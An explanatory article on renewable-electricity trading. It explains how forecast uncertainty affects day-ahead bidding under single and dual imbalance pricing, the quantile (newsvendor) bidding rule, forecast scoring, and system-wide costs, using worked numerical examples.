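# Forecast uncertainty in renewable-energy trading: where point forecasts fail and what that costs the market

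## How renewable electricity is sold before it is produced

Renewable-energy trading is the buying and selling of electricity from sources such as sunlight and wind. The owner of a solar plant or wind farm usually sells its output the day before delivery, before anyone knows how cloudy or windy it will be, so the quantity sold is a forecast. If the plant produces more or less than that, the owner settles the difference afterwards, at a price that was unknown at the time of the sale. How much a bad forecast costs depends on how the seller used it and on the rules of the market.

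### Why supply must match demand at every moment

A power grid does not store electricity, so, as the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid explains, the amount flowing in must always equal the amount flowing out. The alternating current normally has a frequency of 50 hertz (50 oscillations a second). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, according to *What is frequency?* by NESO, the British system operator. NESO must normally keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50, and aims to keep it within 0.2.

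In continental Europe, transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage grid, activate reserves in a fixed order. According to *System frequency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the first reserve reacts to a frequency deviation of just 0.02 hertz and is available within 30 seconds. An automatic reserve replaces it within five minutes, and a manual one follows after fifteen minutes. Below 47.5 hertz, networks and plants disconnect, causing an outage.

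Batteries ease the constraint, but storage is still expensive. Hirth (2026), in *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?*, puts the cost of battery cells at around 60 US dollars per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.20 dollars for natural gas storage. Hirth concludes that electricity in one quarter-hour is a different good from electricity in the next, which makes 35,040 goods a year, each with its own price. A seller without a battery therefore can't make up for producing too little at noon by producing too much at one o'clock.

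### From the auction to the final bill

Trading for a given quarter-hour begins in earnest with the day-ahead auction, which covers most of Europe and takes place at noon on the day before delivery, 12 to 36 hours ahead. Sellers and buyers submit sealed bids for each period. The auction sets a single price where supply meets demand, and every successful seller receives that price, including those who would have accepted less. Since October 2025, the auction has covered 96 quarter-hours at once, according to SDAC (2025), the project that couples the national auctions. Before that, the usual unit was the hour.

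In that time, weather forecasts may improve and power stations may break down. Intraday trading lets sellers and buyers correct the positions they took at noon, which Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026), in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, describe as its main purpose. Europe holds three intraday auctions. Two take place the day before delivery, at 15:00 and 22:00, and the third at 10:00 the next morning. A continuous market also opens at 15:00 and runs alongside the auctions. The exchange keeps a list of open offers and immediately matches each new order with the best one available.

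Late corrections get more expensive as they get larger. In an example from Hirsch and colleagues, a buyer wants 29 megawatts and will pay up to 50 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh, the energy from one megawatt running for an hour). The cheapest offer, at 37 euros, covers only 22 megawatts, so the remaining 7 come from the next offer, at 45 euros. German traders can make these corrections until 30 minutes before delivery, or 5 minutes if the buyer and seller are in the same grid operator's area. According to Hirth, about two-thirds of the trades happen in the last two hours.

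At delivery, meters record what each party fed in or took out. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) makes market participants responsible for the imbalances they cause. In imbalance settlement, a generator that fell short of its contracts must buy the missing energy, and one that produced too much must sell the excess. The company Elexon runs the settlement in Britain, and its *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide* sets out the same rule.

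Suppose the owner of a solar plant sells 10 MWh for one period in the day-ahead auction at 60 euros per MWh. The plant delivers 8 MWh, and the imbalance price turns out to be 110 euros per MWh. The owner receives 600 euros from the auction, pays 220 euros for the missing 2 MWh, and keeps 380 euros. If the owner had sold exactly 8 MWh, they would have earned 480 euros.

The loss of 100 euros is the size of the error, 2 MWh, times the price spread, which is the imbalance price minus the day-ahead price:

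revenue = 60 × 8 + (110 − 60) × (8 − 10) = 480 − 100 = 380 euros

*On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* (Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis, 2006) splits a wind farm's revenue in the same way, into the value of its actual production at the day-ahead price and the cost of its imbalance. The split is useful because the forecast affects only the second part.

Transmission system operators calculate the imbalance price with a formula rather than setting it through trades. The formula is typically based on what they paid for balancing energy, and it differs between countries. The imbalance price tends to be higher than the day-ahead price when the system is short of power and lower when there is a surplus.

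### One imbalance price or two

The solar plant lost money because it was short when the system was also short. Under single pricing, surplus and shortfall in the same period settle at the same price, so an error that helps balance the system earns money. Under dual pricing they settle at different prices, and a deviation in either direction can cost money. The table continues the example, with 10 MWh sold in advance at 60 euros per MWh. If the plant had sold exactly what it produced, it would have earned 480 euros for 8 MWh and 720 euros for 12 MWh.

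| Imbalance rule | Plant delivers 8 MWh | Plant delivers 12 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Single price of 110 euros (system short) | 380 euros, a loss of 100 | 820 euros, a gain of 100 |
| Single price of 40 euros (system in surplus) | 520 euros, a gain of 40 | 680 euros, a loss of 40 |
| Dual pricing, 110 for shortfall and 40 for surplus | 380 euros, a loss of 100 | 680 euros, a loss of 40 |

Compass Lexecon's *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026), a consultancy report on European practice, explains that single pricing can encourage parties to deviate from their schedules on purpose when this helps the system, while dual pricing encourages them to stay balanced whatever the system needs. Behaviour also depends on laws and contracts, which in Norway prevent parties from deviating to help the system even though the country has single pricing.

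Single pricing is now the norm, and by June 2026 only the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal still had dual pricing. All three apply it only in periods when the operator has called for both extra energy and reductions, according to *TSOs’ Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology (ISHM)* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission system operators. Such periods make up about two-thirds of the time in Spain. In Britain, Elexon's *Imbalance Pricing* still lists a buy price and a sell price for each half-hour, but the two are now equal.

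In a study that assumes dual pricing, nearly every forecast error costs the seller money. In Germany and Britain today, however, some errors earn the seller money, and the most profitable quantity to sell can differ from the expected output.

### Households and local markets

A prosumer is a household, farm or firm that both uses and produces electricity, usually with solar panels and sometimes with a battery. In a local energy market, neighbours trade with each other before trading with the grid. One form is peer-to-peer trading, in which one household sells directly to another. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (Moosbrugger, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, the energy community, as a group that produces, manages and consumes energy locally over the public grid.

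Trading software in such a market has to forecast both the panels' output and the household's consumption, called its load. The load of one home is much harder to forecast than that of a city. One person switching on an oven an hour late can spoil the forecast for a single house, but across a hundred thousand houses, some ovens go on late and others early, so most of the errors cancel.

Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, give this a formula. For a group of customers with average hourly consumption W,

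relative error = √(a/W + b)

The term a/W comes from the customers' independent habits and shrinks as the group grows. The term b is the part that pooling cannot remove. If b were zero, a group four times as large would have half the relative error. Sevlian and Rajagopal fitted a slightly more flexible version to a year of meter data from more than 180,000 customers of a Californian utility. With the simplest forecasting model, b became the larger term at around 2.2 MWh an hour, roughly the consumption of two thousand average homes. Adding customers beyond that point reduced the relative error only a little.

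The *FETS Benchmark* (2026) compared newer forecasting models on many kinds of energy data. The loads of individual homes were still among the hardest series to predict, and countrywide loads were among the easiest. A neighbourhood market is near the difficult end of this range. Its solar output is also hard to predict because all the panels on a street lie under the same cloud, so their forecast errors cancel out far less than errors in predicting when each home uses its oven.

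### Point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts

A point (or deterministic) forecast gives one number for each period, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible values, which can be expressed as a mean with a variance, a set of scenarios, or a list of quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome is expected to stay below with a stated probability, and the 50% quantile is the median.

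The solar plant might have the same point forecast for noon, 10 MWh, on two days with different weather. On the first day the weather is settled, and the 10% and 90% quantiles are 9 and 11 MWh. On the second day there is morning fog that may or may not lift, and the 10% quantile is 4 MWh, the median is 11 MWh and the 90% quantile is 13 MWh. The owner can't distinguish these days from the point forecast alone, but can see from the quantiles that the second day carries a one-in-ten chance of producing less than 4 MWh, and can keep some charge in a battery or plan to watch the intraday market closely.

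The 10 in this example is a mean. Pinson and colleagues point out that methods built to minimise squared error, as many forecasting methods are, estimate the mean. On the foggy day, the mean lies between the result if the fog lifts and the result if it stays, and is not an especially likely result itself.

One outcome is very little evidence of whether a probabilistic forecast was good. An output of 3 MWh on the foggy day does not show that a 10% quantile of 4 MWh was wrong, since output should fall below that quantile one time in ten. We can instead check the forecast's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Over 200 days, output should fall below the 10% quantile on about 20.

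Calibration is necessary but fairly easy to achieve. A forecaster who issued the plant's long-run distribution for noon every day, whatever the weather, would be roughly calibrated over the years but of little use to a trader. The forecast should also be sharp, with ranges as narrow as the evidence allows. Pinson and colleagues tested three sets of forecasts for a Danish wind farm over a year, and in all three the observed frequencies stayed within two percentage points of the stated ones. One set still scored better overall than a slightly better-calibrated one because its ranges were narrower.

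The pinball score covers both qualities. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, used it to rank the contestants' forecasts. For a quantile forecast q with stated probability α, and an outcome y, the score is

α × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q

and a lower score is better. If the plant produces 8 MWh on the foggy day, the 10% quantile of 4 scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the median of 11 scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the 90% quantile of 13 scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The average is 0.8. Had the plant produced only 3 MWh, the 10% quantile would have scored 0.9 for a miss of a single megawatt-hour, since output should seldom fall below it.

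The unequal weights give the forecaster a reason to be honest. If the forecaster raises q slightly, the score gets worse at the rate 1 − α when the outcome lands below q and better at the rate α when it lands above. In expectation, the two effects balance when the chance of landing below q is α, which makes q the α quantile. Reporting a higher or lower number can only worsen the expected score.

The continuous ranked probability score does the same for a whole distribution. The forecast is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, showing for each quantity the probability of producing that much or less. The actual outcome is a step from 0 to 1 at the quantity produced. The score adds up the squared gap between the curve and the step, and it equals twice the pinball score averaged over all quantiles. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so analysts can compare point and probabilistic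 forecasts on one scale.

Neither score measures what an error costs in euros. A 2 MWh error costs the solar plant 100 euros when the spread is 50 euros per MWh, and nothing when the spread is zero.

### Which losses are real costs

A loss in euros may not be a loss to the market as a whole. Market efficiency measures how close the market comes to meeting demand at the lowest total cost, and a payment that only moves money between parties does not change that total.

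In the period when the solar plant lost 100 euros, a nearby wind farm might have produced 2 MWh more than it had sold. Under single pricing, the solar plant would pay 220 euros and the wind farm would receive the same amount. The two errors would cancel, so no power station would have to run to correct them, and the solar plant's loss would be a transfer to the wind farm.

Now suppose there is no such wind farm. The operator has to start a fast gas plant that costs 110 euros per MWh to run, although a slower plant could have supplied the same 2 MWh at 60 euros per MWh with a day's notice. In this case, meeting demand does cost 100 euros more. In Hirth's model, too, fewer plants can respond at short notice, so a late error moves the price further than an early one. The solar plant's bill is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which one had occurred.

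Imbalance charges can also be deliberately set above the cost of balancing. Ten countries in Compass Lexecon's survey add a component to the imbalance price purely to strengthen the incentive to stay balanced. These payments are transfers, but they can affect real costs by changing how market participants behave. ENTSO-E argues that if the incentives are too weak, grid operators have to intervene more often and at greater expense.

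Suppose a plant earns 100,000 euros a year when its owner always sells the point forecast. The owner could earn 102,000 by using the whole forecast distribution, and 110,000 with perfect knowledge of the outcome. Forecast errors therefore cost the owner 10,000 euros, of which 2,000 comes from ignoring uncertainty and can be recovered with the forecasts the owner already has. The other 8,000 is the value of perfect information, which no better use of the same forecast can recover. Either amount may consist partly of transfers from other market participants, so the owner's extra 2,000 euros make the market more efficient only to the extent that they reflect fuel saved or an expensive plant left switched off.

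## Why the best bid is often not the best guess

An owner who sells the amount in the point forecast will sometimes deliver too much and sometimes too little. If a surplus costs less than a shortfall of the same size, the owner can earn more on average by selling less than expected and accepting a surplus more often. How much less to sell depends on how uncertain the output is, which a point forecast does not show.

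A newspaper seller has the same problem, having to order tomorrow's copies before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses the purchase price of each unsold copy and the profit on each sale missed for lack of copies. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Its solution applies to electricity under dual pricing if the electricity seller is too small to move any price (a price-taker) and cares only about average revenue.

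### The optimal quantile under dual pricing

Under the dual prices in the solar plant's example, the owner earns 60 euros per MWh in the day-ahead auction and 40 for a surplus, and pays 110 for a shortfall. Each surplus megawatt-hour costs the owner 20 euros, because it earns 40 instead of the auction's 60. Each missing one costs 50, because the owner received 60 for it and has to pay 110.

Now suppose the owner considers selling slightly more in advance. If the plant produces enough to cover the extra amount, the owner gains 20 euros per MWh. If it doesn't, the owner loses 50. Let F(x) be the probability that output falls below x, the quantity sold. Selling more is worthwhile as long as

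20 × (1 − F(x)) > 50 × F(x)

As x grows, a shortfall becomes more likely and the advantage shrinks. It is gone when F(x) reaches 20/70, or 28.6%. The best bid is therefore the 28.6% quantile of output. For any pair of costs,

optimal quantile = unit cost of a surplus / (unit cost of a surplus + unit cost of a shortfall)

In *Comparison of the economic impact of different wind power forecast systems*, Alessandrini, Davò and colleagues (2014) make the same argument directly in terms of prices, which in this example gives (60 − 40)/(110 − 40). They credit the argument to Roulston and colleagues (2003).

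If we treat the bid as a forecast of the 28.6% quantile, the imbalance cost is exactly 70 euros times the bid's pinball score. A surplus of 3 MWh, for instance, scores 0.286 × 3 = 0.857, which corresponds to a cost of 60 euros. A forecaster who minimises this score therefore also minimises the owner's imbalance cost.

The rule does not use the mean, even when surplus and shortfall cost the same. The best bid is then the median, which on the foggy day was 11 MWh, while the mean was 10. If surplus costs 20 and shortfall costs 50, interpolating between the foggy day's quantiles gives a bid of about 7.2 MWh. With the same costs, the bid on the settled day is about 9.5 MWh if the median is 10. The two days have the same point forecast, but their best bids differ by more than 2 MWh.

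### When the prices are uncertain too

The owner does not know the imbalance prices when bidding. Bremnes (2004) described the quantile rule for wind power, and Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007) applied it with yearly or quarterly averages of past imbalance prices. Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, extended it to use a price forecast for each hour.

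Their proof begins with the expected imbalance cost of selling x when the output is Y:

E[shortfall cost × max(x − Y, 0)] + E[surplus cost × max(Y − x, 0)]

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes, and the costs are per MWh. If the unit costs are independent of the plant's output, each term splits into an average unit cost times an average quantity. The owner can therefore replace each uncertain unit cost with its average, but still needs the whole distribution of output. This gives the ordinary newsvendor problem, whose solution Zugno and colleagues take from a textbook by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

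This matters because of how dual pricing worked in the Danish market they studied. Deviations that helped the system were settled at the day-ahead price, so in any hour at least one of the two unit costs was zero. An owner who knew the system's direction could have avoided any penalty by selling either nothing or the plant's full capacity, depending on that direction. Suppose instead that the owner expects the system to be in surplus half the time, when the plant's extra energy earns 20 euros, and short the other half, when missing energy costs 160. The expected unit costs are again 20 and 50, so the best bid is the 28.6% quantile.

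Independence is a strong assumption, because wind that exceeds the forecast at one farm probably does so at neighbouring farms too, so the system tends to have a surplus when the farm does. Zugno and colleagues acknowledge that weather can drive both output and prices in a small power system, and leave the problem to later research. Where it does, an owner should use the expected cost of a surplus in the hours when the farm has one, which can be well above the average over all hours.

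Recent research still starts from the quantile rule. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) and *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025) both use it for a risk-neutral wind producer under dual pricing, and the second also allows for forecasts given as scenarios. With 100 equally likely scenarios and the costs above, the owner would rank the scenarios by output and sell the 29th-lowest amount.

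### What the distribution is worth

Suppose the plant's output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 MWh. The mean is 5 MWh and the 28.6% quantile is 2.86. With perfect foresight, the owner would sell the exact output every time and earn 60 × 5 = 300 euros on average. Any other bid x loses

50 × x²/20 + 20 × (10 − x)²/20 euros

on average, where x²/20 is the average shortfall and (10 − x)²/20 is the average surplus. The table compares four ways of bidding.

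| Quantity sold | Average cost of shortfalls | Average cost of surpluses | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWh, the mean | 62.5 euros | 25.0 euros | 212.5 euros |
| 4.57 MWh, from an overconfident forecast | 52.2 euros | 29.5 euros | 218.3 euros |
| 2.86 MWh, the optimal quantile | 20.4 euros | 51.0 euros | 228.6 euros |
| The exact output, known in advance | 0 | 0 | 300 euros |

An owner who bids the mean forecast loses 87.5 euros to uncertainty. Choosing the bid from the whole forecast distribution recovers 16.1 euros of that. Only a perfect forecast would recover the remaining 71.4 euros, the value of perfect information.

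The optimal bid leads to a surplus in 71% of periods and looks like a poor forecast. Its average error is larger than the mean forecast's, but the owner accepts this because most of the errors are now surpluses, which cost less than shortfalls.

The overconfident forecast in the table has the right mean but gives a range of only 4 to 6 MWh. Its 28.6% quantile is 4.57 MWh. An owner who sells this amount is right to sell less than the mean but still sells too much, and gains 5.8 euros over selling the mean, about a third of the gain from a calibrated forecast. If output did stay between 4 and 6 MWh, using the distribution would gain only 3.2 euros over selling the mean, because there would be less uncertainty to respond to.

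Errors in the expected prices can do more harm. In this example, missing the best bid by d MWh costs 3.5 × d² euros. An owner who expects a shortfall price of 80 instead of 110 thinks the two unit costs are equal, sells the median of 5 MWh, and loses the whole 16.1-euro gain from the best bid. An owner who gets the costs the wrong way round sells the 71.4% quantile, or 7.14 MWh, and earns only 164.3 euros, 48 less than from selling the mean. The quantile rule maximises expected revenue only if the forecasts of output and prices are right. In the Danish test, Zugno and colleagues found that bids kept close to the point forecast earned more than the theoretical optimum, and they attribute this to forecast errors.

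### Single pricing and the disappearing output forecast

Under single pricing, a surplus and a shortfall settle at the same price, and the newsvendor argument no longer works. For a price-taker,

revenue = day-ahead price × x + imbalance price × (Y − x)

= imbalance price × Y + (day-ahead price − imbalance price) × x

The bid x appears only in the last term, so expected revenue is a straight line in x. Its slope is the expected day-ahead price minus the expected imbalance price. If the owner expects the imbalance price to be lower than the day-ahead price, the best bid is the plant's full capacity. If the owner expects it to be higher, the best bid is zero, regardless of how much output the owner forecasts in either case.

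Browell (2017), in *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market*, derived this all-or-nothing rule for British wind farms and noted that, without a limit on the quantity sold, the best bid would be infinite. The rule depends on the probability that the system will be short of power. Suppose the single imbalance price is 110 euros when the system is short and 40 when it has a surplus, and the day-ahead price is 60. The expected imbalance price equals the day-ahead price when the probability of a shortage is

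(60 − 40)/(110 − 40) = 28.6%

This is the same ratio that specified a quantile of the plant's output under dual pricing, but here it is the probability of a system shortage above which the owner should sell nothing.

Suppose the probability of a shortage is 20%, which makes the expected imbalance price 54 euros, and the price does not depend on the plant's output. An owner who knows nothing about the weather and sells the full capacity of 10 MWh earns 330 euros on average, while one who knows the output perfectly and sells exactly that amount earns only 300. Knowing the output would not help the first owner, who would sell 10 MWh anyway, but knowing the system's direction would raise their average revenue by 100 euros, to 430.

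*Value of Forecast for a wind power plant Owner* (2021), a report by the consultancy Ea Energy Analyses for an International Energy Agency wind-forecasting programme, likewise concludes that even a perfect wind forecast has no value to an owner who bids in this way. Browell points out that single pricing gives wind farms little reason to provide accurate forecasts, which is awkward for grid operators.

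If the farm's wind forecast errors tend to be in the same direction as the system's, the farm sells its surpluses at low prices and covers its shortfalls at high ones. This lowers average revenue but does not change the best bid, because the correlation affects only the first term of the formula, imbalance price × Y, which does not depend on the bid.

Uncertainty about the system still matters. Suppose the probability of a shortage is 40%. A point forecast would predict a surplus, and an owner who treated that as certain would sell the full capacity. But the expected imbalance price is 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 40 = 68 euros, so the best bid is zero. Treating the surplus as certain costs the owner 80 euros on average, or 8 euros for each of the 10 MWh sold. In Browell's test on British data, selling based on a yes-or-no forecast of the system's direction also earned less than selling the forecast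 output, while selling based on probabilities earned more.

### When the seller moves the imbalance price

The all-or-nothing rule assumes that the plant's deviation does not affect the imbalance price. That may be reasonable for a small solar plant but not for a large wind farm. Ea Energy Analyses found that the German system's imbalance averaged only about 100 MWh per quarter-hour in 2019 and 2020. A 100-megawatt wind farm that sold nothing and then ran at full power would add a surplus of 25 MWh in each quarter-hour.

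Belgium's system is smaller still. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025) reports that its imbalance stayed within 100 megawatts in either direction almost 58% of the time in the first half of 2024. Every Belgian offshore farm has more capacity than that, so a farm that bids all or nothing to exploit a shortage can turn it into a surplus and then have to sell at the low price. When Bruninx and colleagues recalculated past prices to include this effect, the all-or-nothing strategy lost money.

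The simplest way to include the effect is to let the imbalance price fall by k euros per MWh for each megawatt-hour of the seller's own surplus, and rise by the same amount for each megawatt-hour of shortfall. If s is the price spread before the seller has any influence, then

revenue = day-ahead price × Y + s × (Y − x) − k × (Y − x)²

The last term makes revenue quadratic in the bid, so large deviations become expensive whichever way they go. Selling slightly more changes revenue at the rate −s + 2k × (Y − x). Setting the average of this to zero gives

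best bid = expected output − expected spread / (2k)

In this case, the best bid depends only on the mean output and the mean spread. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the best bid is the same as if both quantities were certain to equal their means. The result does not require output and prices to be independent. Zugno and colleagues needed that assumption, and they could use averages for the prices but not for the output.

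Suppose a solar plant in a small market has an output anywhere from 0 to 10 MWh, k is 5 euros, and the spread before the plant's influence is certain to be 10 euros. The best bid is 5 − 10/10 = 4 MWh, which earns 263.3 euros on average, compared with 258.3 for selling the mean. An owner who knew the output in advance would always sell 1 MWh less than that output and earn 305 euros on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 41.7 euros, which is k times the variance of the output. The value of using the distribution is zero, because an owner who treats the mean as certain also sells 4 MWh. An owner with the overconfident forecast of 4 to 6 MWh sells the same amount and so loses nothing.

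The forecaster still has to supply the right single number, which in this model is the mean. Missing the best bid by d MWh costs the owner k × d² euros, and the mean minimises squared error. On the foggy day, bidding the median would put the bid 1 MWh off and cost 5 euros. Browell and colleagues used this quadratic formula to score trading in their 2024 competition, with k set at 0.07 pounds. One team therefore trained a separate forecast for trading to minimise squared error, alongside the quantile forecasts the competition also asked for (*A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power*, 2025).

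Certainty equivalence requires the price to respond linearly, and real imbalance prices do not. In the Belgian system that Bruninx and colleagues describe, the operator uses the cheapest offers of each kind of reserve first. The price climbs in steps and can jump when the system switches between surplus and shortage. In the extreme case, one seller's imbalance always determines whether the system is in surplus or shortage. That seller pays 110 euros when it is short and receives 40 when it has a surplus, as under dual pricing, so its best bid is again the 28.6% quantile.

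Many small sellers can together reach a similar result. Suppose their errors cause all of the system's imbalance and the three prices stay fixed at 60, 40 and 110 euros. Each seller gains by selling less in advance when the probability of a shortage is above 28.6%, and by selling more when it is below. At exactly 28.6%, neither change helps, and their combined sales equal the 28.6% quantile of their combined output. Although the day-ahead price would also move in practice, the example supports a warning by Zugno and colleagues that a strategy designed for one small producer may stop being optimal once many adopt it.

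Sellers who cannot write down how prices respond to their bids may be able to learn it. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (Singhal, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that records the revenue from past bids together with the conditions at the time, such as the wind and demand forecasts. It then tries new bids mainly where past revenue was high or evidence is still limited. The algorithm uses the forecast but needs no explicit distribution of output, and what it learns reflects the uncertainty in past outcomes.

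### What brings the distribution back

Few owners would accept the all-or-nothing strategy even if their plant were small. The owner who sold 10 MWh when the probability of a shortage was 20%, for example, loses 500 euros if the plant produces nothing and the system is short, because the owner receives 600 euros and pays 1,100. If output is certain to be at least 4 MWh, the largest possible loss is 60 euros. The expected revenue is 330 euros in both cases as long as the mean output is 5 MWh, so an owner who worries about losses needs to know the lower end of the output distribution.

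One remedy is to limit how far the bid may be from the forecast. A band of fixed width, such as 20% above or below the expected output, needs only a point forecast. Browell tested this kind of band and an alternative based on quantiles, in which the owner chooses the probability that the imbalance has the profitable sign. At 75%, an owner who wants a surplus sells the 25% quantile, and one who wants a shortfall sells the 75% quantile. If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 MWh, those bids are 2.5 and 7.5 MWh. If the range is 4 to 6 MWh, they are 4.5 and 5.5 MWh.

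Bruninx and colleagues instead cap the expected squared imbalance. This equals the variance of the output plus the squared distance between the bid and the mean, so the owner may sell at most

√(cap − variance)

above or below the expected output. If the cap is 12 and output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 MWh, the variance is 8.3 and the owner may deviate by 1.9 MWh. If the range is 4 to 6 MWh, the variance is only 0.3 and the owner may deviate by 3.4. An overconfident forecast is dangerous here. An owner who believes the narrow range when the wide one is true will have an expected squared imbalance of 20 instead of 12.

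The cap treats surplus and shortfall as equally risky, although a wind farm can often avoid a surplus by turning its turbines down. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that such a farm could give surpluses a smaller weight than shortfalls. They advise against a weight of zero, because turning turbines down affects their lifetime and the owner learns the imbalance price only afterwards. With unequal weights, the owner has to calculate the risk from the full distribution rather than from its mean and variance alone.

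The distribution of solar output is useful to a battery owner if the battery can charge only from the plant's own panels. If it can trade freely with the grid at the same prices as the plant, the owner can run it on prices alone. Suppose stored energy sells for 65 euros per MWh before sunrise or 80 in the evening, while solar energy that does not fit in the battery earns only 20 at noon. Selling one more stored megawatt-hour before sunrise gives up 15 euros, but makes room for solar energy that would earn 60 more in the evening than at noon. Ignoring charging losses, this is worthwhile if the probability that the panels fill the space is above 15/60, or 25%. The owner should therefore make room for the 75% quantile of solar output, which is 7.5 MWh when output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. An owner who relied on the point forecast would make room for only 5 MWh.

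The law may also forbid deliberate imbalances. Ea Energy Analyses calls strategic bidding generally legal unless the bidder exploits a dominant position. But *Optimal bidding in hourly and quarter-hourly electricity price auctions* (2021) describes stricter rules in Germany, whose data Ea used for its case study. Participants there must avoid imbalances and may not speculate against the imbalance price, and the paper's trading model constrains bids accordingly. Owners under such a duty need an output forecast again, though not always the distribution. The mean is enough if they must sell the expected output, but if they must keep large imbalances rare, they need to know how likely those are.

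### How far single pricing has spread

When Browell wrote in 2017, most European electricity markets still had dual pricing. Germany and the Netherlands were among the exceptions, as was Britain from November 2015. Ireland's balancing market used single pricing from its start in 2018, and the Nordic countries adopted it for producers on 1 November 2021, according to Ea Energy Analyses.

EU rules drove much of the later change. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, describes single pricing as the target model. It approved a common method for imbalance settlement on 15 July 2020 and gave grid operators until January 2022 to implement it, according to slides from an ENTSO-E consultation (2026). The method still allows dual pricing under certain conditions. The rules may change again, since ENTSO-E must deliver a final report on further harmonisation by July 2027.

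The newsvendor rule therefore no longer directly describes imbalance costs for most European wind and solar farms. It remains relevant in the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal, which have partial dual pricing, and wherever a seller is large enough to move the system from shortage to surplus.

The same reasoning can apply to a household in a local energy market, even in a country with single pricing. Suppose a household promises solar energy to a neighbour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If its panels produce too little, it has to buy the missing energy from a supplier at 30 cents, and if they produce too much, the supplier pays 8 cents for the excess. A surplus therefore costs the household 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and a shortfall costs 10, so the best amount to promise is the 12/22, or 54.5%, quantile of the panels' spare output. The gap between the supplier's buying and selling prices has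 the same effect as dual pricing.

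## How forecast errors reach prices and total cost

For the market as a whole, a forecast error is costly only if it makes more expensive plants run, wastes wind or sunlight, or leaves demand unmet.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong price

The day-ahead auction accepts the cheapest offers first, an ordering known as the merit order. Wind power costs almost nothing to produce, so the auction accepts the forecast quantity first and other plants cover the rest of demand. If the forecast is too high, the auction schedules too little output from slow plants, such as nuclear and coal stations, which need hours of notice. Fast plants then make up the difference, usually at a higher cost. If the forecast is too low, slow plants produce energy that the wind could have supplied at almost no cost. The day-ahead price is wrong in both cases because it reflects the forecast supply of wind power, not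 the actual supply.

*The role and value of wind power forecasts in electricity markets* (Pinson, 2013) describes an extreme case from Denmark. On Christmas Day 2012, forecasts showed more wind power than the country needed. Consumption was normal for the season, but the day-ahead price for 6 to 7 a.m. was negative, at the lowest level the market allowed. Much of the forecast wind never came. The day's imbalance was 18,684 MWh, or 45% of the predicted wind energy, roughly what 4,000 Danish households use in a year. A low price encourages buyers to use more and slow-starting plants to stay off, which worsens the shortage if the wind then fails.

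### Two plants and a wind farm

Suppose demand for one hour is 100 MW, and wind will supply either 20 or 60 MW with equal probability. A slow plant costs 30 euros per MWh, but its output must be set the day before. A fast plant costs 90 euros per MWh and can start at the last minute. Surplus wind is wasted.

The mean wind forecast is 40 MW, so a market operator who treats it as certain schedules 60 MW from the slow plant, for 1,800 euros. If the wind supplies only 20 MW, the fast plant adds the missing 20 MW for another 1,800 euros. If the wind supplies 60 MW, the extra 20 MW does not reduce the cost.

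An operator who uses the whole distribution would compare the cost of one more megawatt from the slow plant with its average saving. That megawatt costs 30 euros, and half the time it saves 90 euros of fast generation, or 45 euros on average. The operator would therefore schedule 80 MW from the slow plant, enough that the fast plant is never needed.

| Schedule based on | Slow plant | Cost if wind is 20 MW | Cost if wind is 60 MW | Average cost |
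|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean forecast | 60 MW | 3,600 euros | 1,800 euros | 2,700 euros |
| The distribution | 80 MW | 2,400 euros | 2,400 euros | 2,400 euros |
| Perfect foresight | 80 or 40 MW | 2,400 euros | 1,200 euros | 1,800 euros |

Forecast uncertainty costs 900 euros an hour when the operator schedules on the mean forecast. Scheduling on the full distribution saves 300 euros of that. Only a perfect forecast would save the other 600, which is the value of perfect information. All of these amounts are generation costs, so none of the saving is a transfer between market participants.

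The mean forecast is 20 MW too high half the time and 20 MW too low the other half. These errors do not cancel, because forecasting too high costs 1,800 euros while forecasting too low saves nothing. The same happens, less sharply, wherever each additional MWh costs more than the last. If the next 20 MW a system needs would cost 90 euros per MWh and the last 20 MW already running cost 40, a 20 MW shortfall for an hour costs 1,800 euros, while a 20 MW surplus saves only 800.

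Scheduling on the mean also distorts the price. The slow plant sets a day-ahead price of 30 euros, but the price at delivery averages 45 euros, because it is 90 euros when the wind is low and zero when wind is wasted.

Morales and Pineda (2015), in *On the Inefficiency of the Merit Order in Forward Electricity Markets*, derived the best schedule for a system with slow, fast and wind plants. When there is plenty of capacity and no reason to schedule fast plants in advance, the best amount of wind to schedule is the quantile

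cost of the slow plant / cost of the fast plant at short notice

In the example this ratio is 30/90, or 33.3%, and the 33.3% quantile of the wind output is 20 MW. This is the newsvendor rule again, with generation costs in place of imbalance prices.

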